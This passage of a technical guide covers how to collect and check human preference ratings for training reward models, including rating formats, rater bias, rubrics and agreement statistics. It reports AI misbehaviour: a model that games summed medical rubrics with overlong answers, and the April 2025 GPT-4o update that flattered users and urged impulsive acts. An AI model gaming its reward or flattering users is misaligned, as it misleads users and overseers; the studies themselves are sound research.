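| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

A rater who ranks nine responses provides about four times as much information per response as one who ranks two, though counting pairs would overstate the gain as eightfold. The fourfold gain also depends on the rater ranking the fifth and sixth responses as carefully as the first and second, which is doubtful. Four responses seem a sensible compromise for short answers, and two for anything that takes several minutes to read.

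The responses also need to differ, but not too much. Lambert shows a comparison that ChatGPT once gave him, in which the two answers were so similar in content that his choice would have meant little. Comparing a good answer with gibberish adds little to the reward model's training, because the model already scores the good answer higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula can show where the most useful pairs lie. Suppose two responses differ only in how well they support their claims, and the developer wants to learn how much raters care about this. The information from one judgment is then proportional to

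d² × p(1 − p)

where d is the gap between the scores and p is the probability that a rater picks the better response. The first part grows as the responses become more different. The second shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain.

| How raters split | Score gap | Information, compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.08 | under 1% |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 73–27 | 1.0 | 45% |
| 92–8 | 2.4 | 100% |
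| 98–2 | 3.9 | 68% |
| 99.9–0.1 | 6.9 | 11% |

In this simple case, the best pair is one where most raters clearly prefer one response but a few still choose the other. Pairs whose responses barely differ are nearly useless.

Real responses differ in several ways at once, though, so a pair that splits raters evenly may still be worth keeping. Raters may divide 50–50 because the two answers are almost the same, or because one is warmer and the other more accurate. Pairs of the second kind show how raters trade warmth against accuracy. To keep them, a collector can measure how much the texts overlap and remove only the near-duplicates, instead of removing every pair that divides raters.

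When all the candidates come from one model with the same settings, they tend to be near-copies, and Zhang and colleagues' survey found that they can also leave out answers many people want. To add variety and keep the data on-policy, the collector can ask the same model for a brief answer, a detailed one and one that challenges the question. At least one candidate should be an ordinary response, because that is what users will see. Algorithms can also choose which pairs to show, but they make collection more complicated.

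### Users as raters

Many products collect judgments from the people who wrote the prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks the user to choose, and other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and records which one the user selects. Lambert notes that some companies train on these choices and others use them only to compare models.

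User ratings are better evidence of whether a response suited the request than of whether it was correct. Users know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's raters often had to guess. A programmer can also tell whether a fix works in their own project, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the answer.

Users who give ratings are also self-selected. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a response, but only 2% of satisfied users rate it, compared with 6% of dissatisfied users. Of every 1,000 users, 16 press thumbs-up and 12 press thumbs-down, so only 57% of users appear satisfied. Asking a random sample of users to compare two responses reduces this problem, but many will ignore the question.

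For agent work, what the user does next may be more informative than a rating button. Anthropic counted a Claude Code session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. This measure has its own bias. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to say when they are happy with the work.

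Careless users are harder to deal with. A company can test its paid raters with questions whose answers it knows, but it can't control what users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate each user's reliability from ordinary votes. The product takes one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. Their formula is:

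P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model, averaged over prompts. The user's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 74%, a user with an η of 0.2 picks the stronger model about 55% of the time.

The company doesn't know in advance how many of its users are careless, so Cai and Li estimate this with expectation–maximisation. The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It uses this guess and each user's votes to calculate how likely that user is to have each level of attentiveness. It then revises the guess to fit these results, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

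Suppose the method estimates that 80% of users are attentive, with an η of 0.98, and that the rest have an η of 0.2. If μ is 74%, a user who picked the stronger model 35 times out of 50 has a 97% chance of being attentive. The chance falls to 38% for a user who picked it 30 times and to 5% for one who picked it 27 times. The company can then discard the votes of users who are probably careless.

This takes a lot of votes per person. A user who picked the stronger model in four of five votes has an 88% chance of being attentive, not much higher than the 80% the company would have assumed without any votes. Because ChatGPT shows comparisons only occasionally, many users may never cast enough votes.

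Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users (400 in most experiments), who each cast 50 votes. An existing reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on either all the votes or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four main comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. This is a fair test of the statistics, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, whereas real people may read short answers carefully and skim long ones.

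The gap between the two models matters too. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 50%, so the method couldn't distinguish attentive users from careless ones, and filtering left the win rate at 59%. A wide gap makes careless users easier to find, but Cai and Li warn that very poor responses are bad training data and recommend a moderate gap. Their win rates only weakly support this, since the model reached 64% after filtering whether μ was 74% or 98%. The stronger reason to avoid a wide gap is that the product would have to keep showing users bad answers.

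The votes alone aren't enough to estimate μ. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive with a μ of 60%, or have an η of only 0.2 with a μ of 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. With 50 pairs and a true μ of 74%, the margin of error is about ±12 points, half of the 24-point lead over chance that the method depends on, so a few hundred pairs would be safer.

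The main experiments also assume that μ is the same for everyone. Like the reliability weights for paid raters, the method can therefore misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking account of their prompts. A company could also give a small sample of the rejected users a few pairs in which one response is plainly broken. Those who choose correctly were probably paying attention when they cast their original votes, so those votes should go back in the dataset.

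## Choosing the rating question, scale and criteria

Suppose a user asks what temperature makes chicken safe to eat. Answer A is "74°C (165°F), measured in the thickest part." Answer B is a friendly page with headings that explains how to measure the thickest part with a thermometer, how long to rest the meat, what to do if it is underdone and how to store leftovers. But it gives the safe temperature as 63°C, which is the US figure for a beef steak. A hurried rater may well prefer B, and the effect on the reward model depends on what the collector asked the rater to judge.

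The table shows what one rater might record in each format, assuming that a direct question about accuracy prompts the rater to check the temperature.

| Format | The rater records | The reward model receives | Cost to the rater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | B is better | A winner | Lowest | Hides the reason |
| Graded preference | B is slightly better | A winner and a strength | One more decision | Raters use "slightly" differently |
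| Attribute scores | Accuracy: A 5, B 2. Clarity: A 3, B 5 | Several scores per answer | One judgment per attribute | One impression colours every score |
| Rule violations | Factual error: A no, B yes | Yes-or-no labels | Low for obvious faults, high for facts | Misses faults that nobody asked about |
| Rubric | A meets 2 of 6 criteria, B meets 5 | A points total | High to write, lower to apply | Easy points can outweigh a vital one |

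An overall preference records only that response B won, so training on it raises the reward model's score for B's headings, friendly tone and wrong temperature alike.

Graded preference scales usually run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early project used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for ties. A scale without ties forces raters to pick a side when two answers are equally good, which adds noise. Lambert notes that the team reduced the grades to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

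Raters can score accuracy and clarity separately, but the weight given to each can change which answer wins. If answer A scores 5 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and answer B scores 2 and 5, A wins by 8 to 7 with equal weights. If clarity counts double, B wins by 12 to 11. Scores also depend on how generous each rater is, so it helps to show both answers together. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo based their rating form on earlier research that found raters agree most when they see several outputs for one prompt and score each separately.

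*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how hard it is for raters to judge attributes separately. The researchers sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it is no more likely to contain false statements. Raters still reported more factual errors and contradictions in it. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression that affects every later answer.

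Yes-or-no questions about rule violations work best for faults that anyone can see. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed closely on whether a response refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Developers can use the labels to train a separate classifier that overrides the preference score, so a dangerous answer can't win because of its style.

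### How strongly a rater prefers an answer

If raters only choose the better of two responses, their labels don't record how much better it was. A rater who picks A gives the same label whether B was slightly wordy or could have made someone ill.

*ResponseRank* uses strength labels without treating them as exact measurements. It sorts pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest, within a group where the labels are comparable, such as one rater's judgments. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. For two pairs, with a gap of s₁ on the stronger preference and s₂ on the weaker, training tries to maximise:

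P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1s represent a gap of zero, which every pair's gap should exceed. With a single pair, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 2 and 1. If the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference, the loss is about 0.7. If it belongs to the weaker one, the loss is about 1.5, even though the reward model has picked the right winner in both pairs. Bradley–Terry would give the same loss in either case.

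Agreement between raters was the best of several signals of preference strength tested on MultiPref, which has four ratings for each pair. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, the standard method, and matched that method's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because it included the time MultiPref's raters spent judging attributes and writing reasons.

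The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, not ratings. Collecting four ratings for each of 7,000 pairs takes 28,000 ratings, compared with 10,000 for 10,000 pairs rated once. Agreement is therefore cheap to measure only for a collector who already has repeated ratings.

There is limited evidence that people repeat their strong preferences more consistently than their slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had called one answer "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called one "slightly better" (58.6%). The margin of error on this 15-point difference would be about ±22 points even if all 75 judgments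 were independent, which they aren't, because they came from the same ten people. It is plausible that stronger preferences are more consistent, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. That is a lot of judgments to discard for cleaner data. A weak preference still carries some information, so most collectors would do better to keep it and give it less weight in training.

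### What an overall preference rewards

Raters respond to signs of quality that are quicker to see than quality itself. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did.

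They then told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, and checked 300 outputs for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive outputs. They also reported more errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Asking raters directly about errors therefore doesn't remove their bias towards confidence, because they still have to notice the errors. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but the study can't show which caused the other. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the weakness the study found is in the raters, not the models.

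More recently, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for such biases without choosing them in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, they trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

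| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

These are correlations, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects the rater's reason. The averages also hide disagreement, since about 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs. Some preferences reverse between datasets, such as the one for flippant jokes, which help a response on Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Merging such datasets can harm the reward model. In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant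 cues such as text format.

Arena voters' dislike of refusals is a safety problem, because they often chose an answer to a harmful request over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this dislike most strongly. The reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Reversing labels overrules the voters, so it is better suited to projects where raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment than to projects that measure public opinion.

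Length and tone have weaker effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers and a slight one for positive emotion. But a reward model can apply even a mild preference every time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several popular reward models and found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a bonus of 0.64 points. If the reward model gives this whole bonus to the list, it will always score the answer with the list higher when two answers are otherwise equal, even though raters chose the other answer about a third of the time.

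Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature by rewriting answers to add lists, length, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair. The reward models' preferences mostly matched the human majority's on lists, but contradicted them in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness. Adding training pairs in which the version with the added feature loses is worth doing, but it only reduced the average rate of conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%.

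Correcting one bias can also lead to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which balancing the data by length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which raters wanted a longer answer. A collector should therefore test for several biases after each correction, including on prompts where detail is useful.

Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. Preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones in 35.5% of Anthropic's pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment. Excluding ties, raters chose the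 more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this was harmless support for valid claims, which weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points on Arena and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

The wording of the question may explain part of this contrast. Anthropic's raters were supposed to pick the more helpful response as if they had made the request themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment's raters were instructed to rely only on their own opinions and values. A rater playing a user may reward agreement that they wouldn't want for themselves. But the responses and raters also differed, so only an experiment that changed the wording alone could show whether it mattered.

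### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up button records only whether the user liked an answer at that moment, while most rating forms cover more. Giving these ratings too much weight can make a model too eager to please, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

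The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal puts a candid answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.3. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2, but adding both puts it behind by 0.1.

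OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both measured immediate approval. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. The next day, it began to roll back fully to the old version.

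In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account separates the effects of the different changes, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A cautious collector could use the thumbs-down to find faults and give the thumbs-up little weight. If the answer gave advice, the collector could also ask some users a week later whether it had served them well.

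### When criteria conflict

Even a careful rater may not know which answer to prefer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, another says to see a doctor, and a third tells the user to relax. Raters following the same instructions could each choose a different answer, depending on whether they give priority to accuracy, involving experts or avoiding alarm.

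The researchers call this freedom "discretion" and measured it in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. Using the 21 seed statements from the Collective Constitutional AI project as principles, they asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each principle. In about 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either no principle applied or all those that did favoured the same response.

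When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters tended to put avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty ahead of being helpful, though no principle always took priority. This order was reasonable for a dataset about avoiding harm, but the raters had worked it out themselves.

More surprisingly, raters often chose one response when the principles all favored the other. This happened in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and a rater may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, mainly because the consensus came from its own judgments. These disagreements are best used to identify pairs to inspect.

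PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for which response was more helpful and which was safer. For each type of label, the researchers ranked the principles by how often the labels agreed with them. The overall ranking ordered 25.6% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. The researchers interpret this as a sign that raters gave more weight to helpfulness than to safety in their overall choices, but the gap is small given that each estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. It is clearer that the overall ranking matched neither of the others, so a collector can't recover the separate judgments from the overall labels afterwards.

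Instructions can leave less to raters' judgment by ranking the criteria. A strict ranking works when one fault should decide the comparison. For example, an answer with an error that could injure someone should lose to an answer without one, even if it is better written. For milder conflicts, such as brevity against detail, a strict ranking would let a trivial advantage on the first criterion outweigh a large one on the second. Worked examples are better for showing raters how to balance these criteria.

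For general preference collection, a short form can cover most of this. Raters first mark whether either answer contains a fault from a brief list of serious ones, then give a graded preference, with a tie option, and have space to give a reason. In the chicken example, a rater could say that B is more pleasant and still mark the error that should make it lose. The reasons help with auditing. When Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 choices in Community Alignment with the features their method found, 60.4% of the raters' explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

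### Rubrics written by specialists

A rubric moves much of the human work from judging answers to deciding what a good answer needs. Once a specialist has written a rubric for a prompt, a model can use it to grade any number of responses.

The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. It covers seven themes and scores answers along five dimensions, and 1,000 of the conversations are deliberately hard. The survey reports that leading models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third below their average. They were especially weak in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

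Training usually turns a rubric into a reward by adding up points:

score = points for criteria met / total positive points

Harmful features carry negative points, and the score can't go below 0 or above 1. A rubric for the chicken question might give 5 points for the right temperature, 2 each for measuring the thickest part, using a thermometer and dealing with underdone meat, and 1 each for resting times and leftovers. The accurate answer would get 7 of the 13 points, and the one that could make someone ill would get 8.

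When a score is a plain sum, a response can fail a criterion labelled essential and make up the lost points on other criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write rubrics with criteria marked Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. It defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but in a plain sum the omission only lowers the score.

Reinforcement learning exploits this weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on summed medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both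 of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Cutting answers by 42% left the second score unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and giving credit only when an answer met a whole group. Their full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the doctors' shared ones. Both scores were better than a plain sum's, but the score on the shared criteria was still well below the untrained model's.

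Grouping would also change the chicken result. If the temperature and where to measure it form one group worth 7 points, and the other advice forms a second group worth 6, the accurate answer wins 7 to 6.

A model scored the answers in these experiments, not doctors. The damage varied by subject. In medicine, two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs, but both preferred the trained model in everyday dialogue and writing. Summed rubrics seem most dangerous when one decision matters more than the rest of the answer.

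The model that applies the rubric can also make mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak grader and a strong one, then had three leading models check the grades. On medical questions, the share of the weak grader's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

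The most common mistake, in 33% of the cases, was giving credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. Graders also credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a response on the right topic without the required point. This suggests that each criterion should check one explicit thing. But single-point criteria also make it easiest for a response to offset a missed point by meeting others when the scores are summed. A collector could have the grader check each point separately and then use ordinary code to require all the points in a vital group, though this combination needs testing.

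Better grading doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had improved completeness but reduced factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness. Vague criteria also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to reward flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model on rubrics that stressed them. It wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained on rubrics that played those values down. A criterion such as "corrects the user's mistake without belittling them" is safer than "is supportive".

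Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so some teams use the same rubric for many prompts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) builds general medical rubrics from recurring principles and reports results competitive with those from rubrics that people wrote for each case, at much lower cost. The savings could pay for specialists to write a second set of criteria that is never used in training, and for some comparisons in which raters see no rubric. If the model's score on the training rubric rises while its score on the second set or its results in those comparisons fall, the developer should stop and revise the rubric.

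## Checking the ratings and the reward model

A team can choose its raters, prompts and questions carefully and still collect labels that train the wrong behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project where this happened. Raters picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article, and the largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices. The trained models copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

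Raters preferred the copying models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary even more often, 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Copying is also quick to check for, so a rater who looked mainly for that could work fast.

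On the Reddit task, two researchers chose the same summary 61% of the time, and two raters did so 46% of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, when random choice would give 25%. The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. The team calculated these figures only after collecting the data.

### Checks before and during collection

The first check is a pilot in which the researchers do the task themselves. Stiennon and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's next summarisation project, compared many summaries, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for everyone else. A pilot can also test for shortcuts. If Ziegler's team had included some summaries that only copied the first three sentences of the source text, it could have seen that raters preferred copying before paying for 60,000 choices.

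The next step is to calibrate raters against worked examples. Stiennon's raters were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Where raters are supposed to give their own opinions, the examples should teach the procedure, such as reading both responses to the end, without indicating which response is better.

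Once collection starts, hidden gold items can catch raters who stop paying attention. In Ziegler's project, the data company Scale AI had a small group of trusted raters label a large set of items and kept those on which several agreed. It mixed these items into the real work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the gold summaries all came from the untrained model, so they became easier to recognise as the trained model's style changed. Gold items therefore need replacing whenever the model changes.

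Checking raters with gold items, which have known answers, is also slow. If 5% of items are gold, a rater completes 200 ratings before the collector has ten answers to check. Even then, with two choices per item, someone clicking at random gets at least eight of the ten right about 5% of the time.

Giving the same item to several raters shows how far they agree, and Stiennon's team drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool for this purpose. Giving a rater the same item again some days later, with the two responses in the opposite order, shows whether that person has a stable opinion or tends to pick the response on the left.

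The last check is to review each batch before training on it. Ziegler's labels went into training almost continuously, so by the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model had sometimes already been trained on that person's labels. Stiennon's team switched to large batches. A reviewer can compare each batch with the previous one on agreement with researchers, time per item, the share of ties and how often the longer response wins. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to look at the ratings themselves.

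Weak labels can still be worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help. Their raters had already passed a screening, so the result doesn't justify keeping spam. It does suggest that checks are most useful for correcting instructions and raters early.

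### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. It can look high simply because one answer is common. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harmful advice:

| | B says harmful | B says fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A says fine | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 responses. But at least one of them flagged ten responses, and they agreed on only two of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they did here:

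κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it copes with items that some of them skipped:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

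In the example, alpha is also 0.29. It can account for how far apart two ratings are. On a five-point scale, if the collector uses squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Kappa depends on how common the fault is. For example, two raters might each correctly label 95% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones, and err independently. If half of the responses are harmful, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are, it falls to 0.45, even though the raters are just as accurate. So it's safest to publish the whole table along with the statistic. For preference pairs in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

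### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each pair has a right answer, and every rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. This also limits how often a reward model can match a single rater's labels. Even a model that always picked the right answer would match only 84% of them, because the other 16% are wrong.

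The ceiling may be lower, because the formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters agree unanimously on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, no reward model can do better than 50% on the random ones, and the ceiling falls to the agreement rate. For other mixtures of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's value.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
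|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 72.6% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

InstructGPT's reward model matched 69.6% of the choices made by raters it had not trained on, which is between 3 and 14 percentage points below the best possible result.

Collecting several ratings of the same item narrows this range. In Stiennon's data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and researchers judged as accurately as raters, the majority of three raters should match a researcher about 78% of the time. If raters disagreed only on pairs where everyone was guessing, the majority would match a researcher 72% of the time, the same as a single rater. The majority actually matched 77% of the time. At least for those summaries, most disputed pairs seem to have had a right answer that more raters could find.

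Both ceilings also depend on raters making their mistakes independently. If raters share a misconception, they agree more often than you would expect from their accuracy, and a reward model that matches their ratings has learned the misconception too.

The arithmetic is the same if raters disagree because their preferences truly differ. If 84% of people prefer A in every pair and 16% prefer B, and nobody is mistaken, agreement is still about 73%. But there are no errors to remove, and more ratings only measure the split more precisely. A good reward model should then predict 84% for A, but accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because a model that predicts 84% and one that predicts 99% are both right 84% of the time. Their average losses under the Bradley–Terry formula are 0.44 and 0.75, and the second is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by always predicting 50–50. On contested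 questions, a collector should therefore report the loss as well as the accuracy.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreement can come from the item, the rater or the wording of the task. Xu and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous item from a reading test. A hundred people judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said it was undecided and one said it contradicted the sentence. The answer depends on whether a general rule about technology has to cover electronics.

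Plain mistakes seem to explain a minority of disagreements between raters. *Diverging Preferences*, as cited by Xu and colleagues, found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Asking raters for their reasons helps to distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, though not in every case.

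The effect of the task's wording is harder to isolate. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students rate 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in two formats. In one format, the students scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. Each pair had the same two raters in both formats.

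Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Two students made the same choice on 54% of pairs when the researchers inferred choices from scores, and on 59% when the students chose directly. But a student's choices matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed between formats. Their overlap was 0.25, on a measure where 1 would mean the same pairs were disputed in both formats and chance alone would give a little over 0.1.

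Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. Their data firmly support the finding that few pairs are disputed in every format. The evidence for the role of the design is weaker, because no student repeated the same format. Some students might have changed their minds anyway, as people do when they judge the same pair twice.

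Repeating a small set of items can separate the causes if some raters see them unchanged and others see them with new wording.

| What the repeats show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters split, but each repeats their own answer | Different tastes or an ambiguous prompt | Keep the split and ask for reasons |
| One rater differs from the others on many items | Carelessness or a different standard | Check gold items, then talk to the rater |
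| Raters reverse their own answers with nothing changed | Near-ties or tiredness | Allow ties and shorten sessions |
| Most answers move when the wording changes | The question | Rewrite it and repeat the pilot |

Dropping disputed pairs raises agreement statistics but doesn't necessarily improve the data. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the strongest disagreement, kappa for direct choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64. Removing disagreement was bound to raise kappa, and they didn't test whether a reward model learned more from the remaining pairs.

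### Raters who use AI without saying so

A rater paid per item can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its answer. The collector then pays human rates for AI feedback, and the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences and mistakes.

The standard checks can make such data look better. Suppose that honest raters are right 84% of the time and agree with one another 73% of the time. Then 60% of raters start copying one chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time. Because the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same pair, any two raters who copy it always agree, and overall agreement rises to 83%. The formula above would then put raters' accuracy at about 90%, although it is still 84%.

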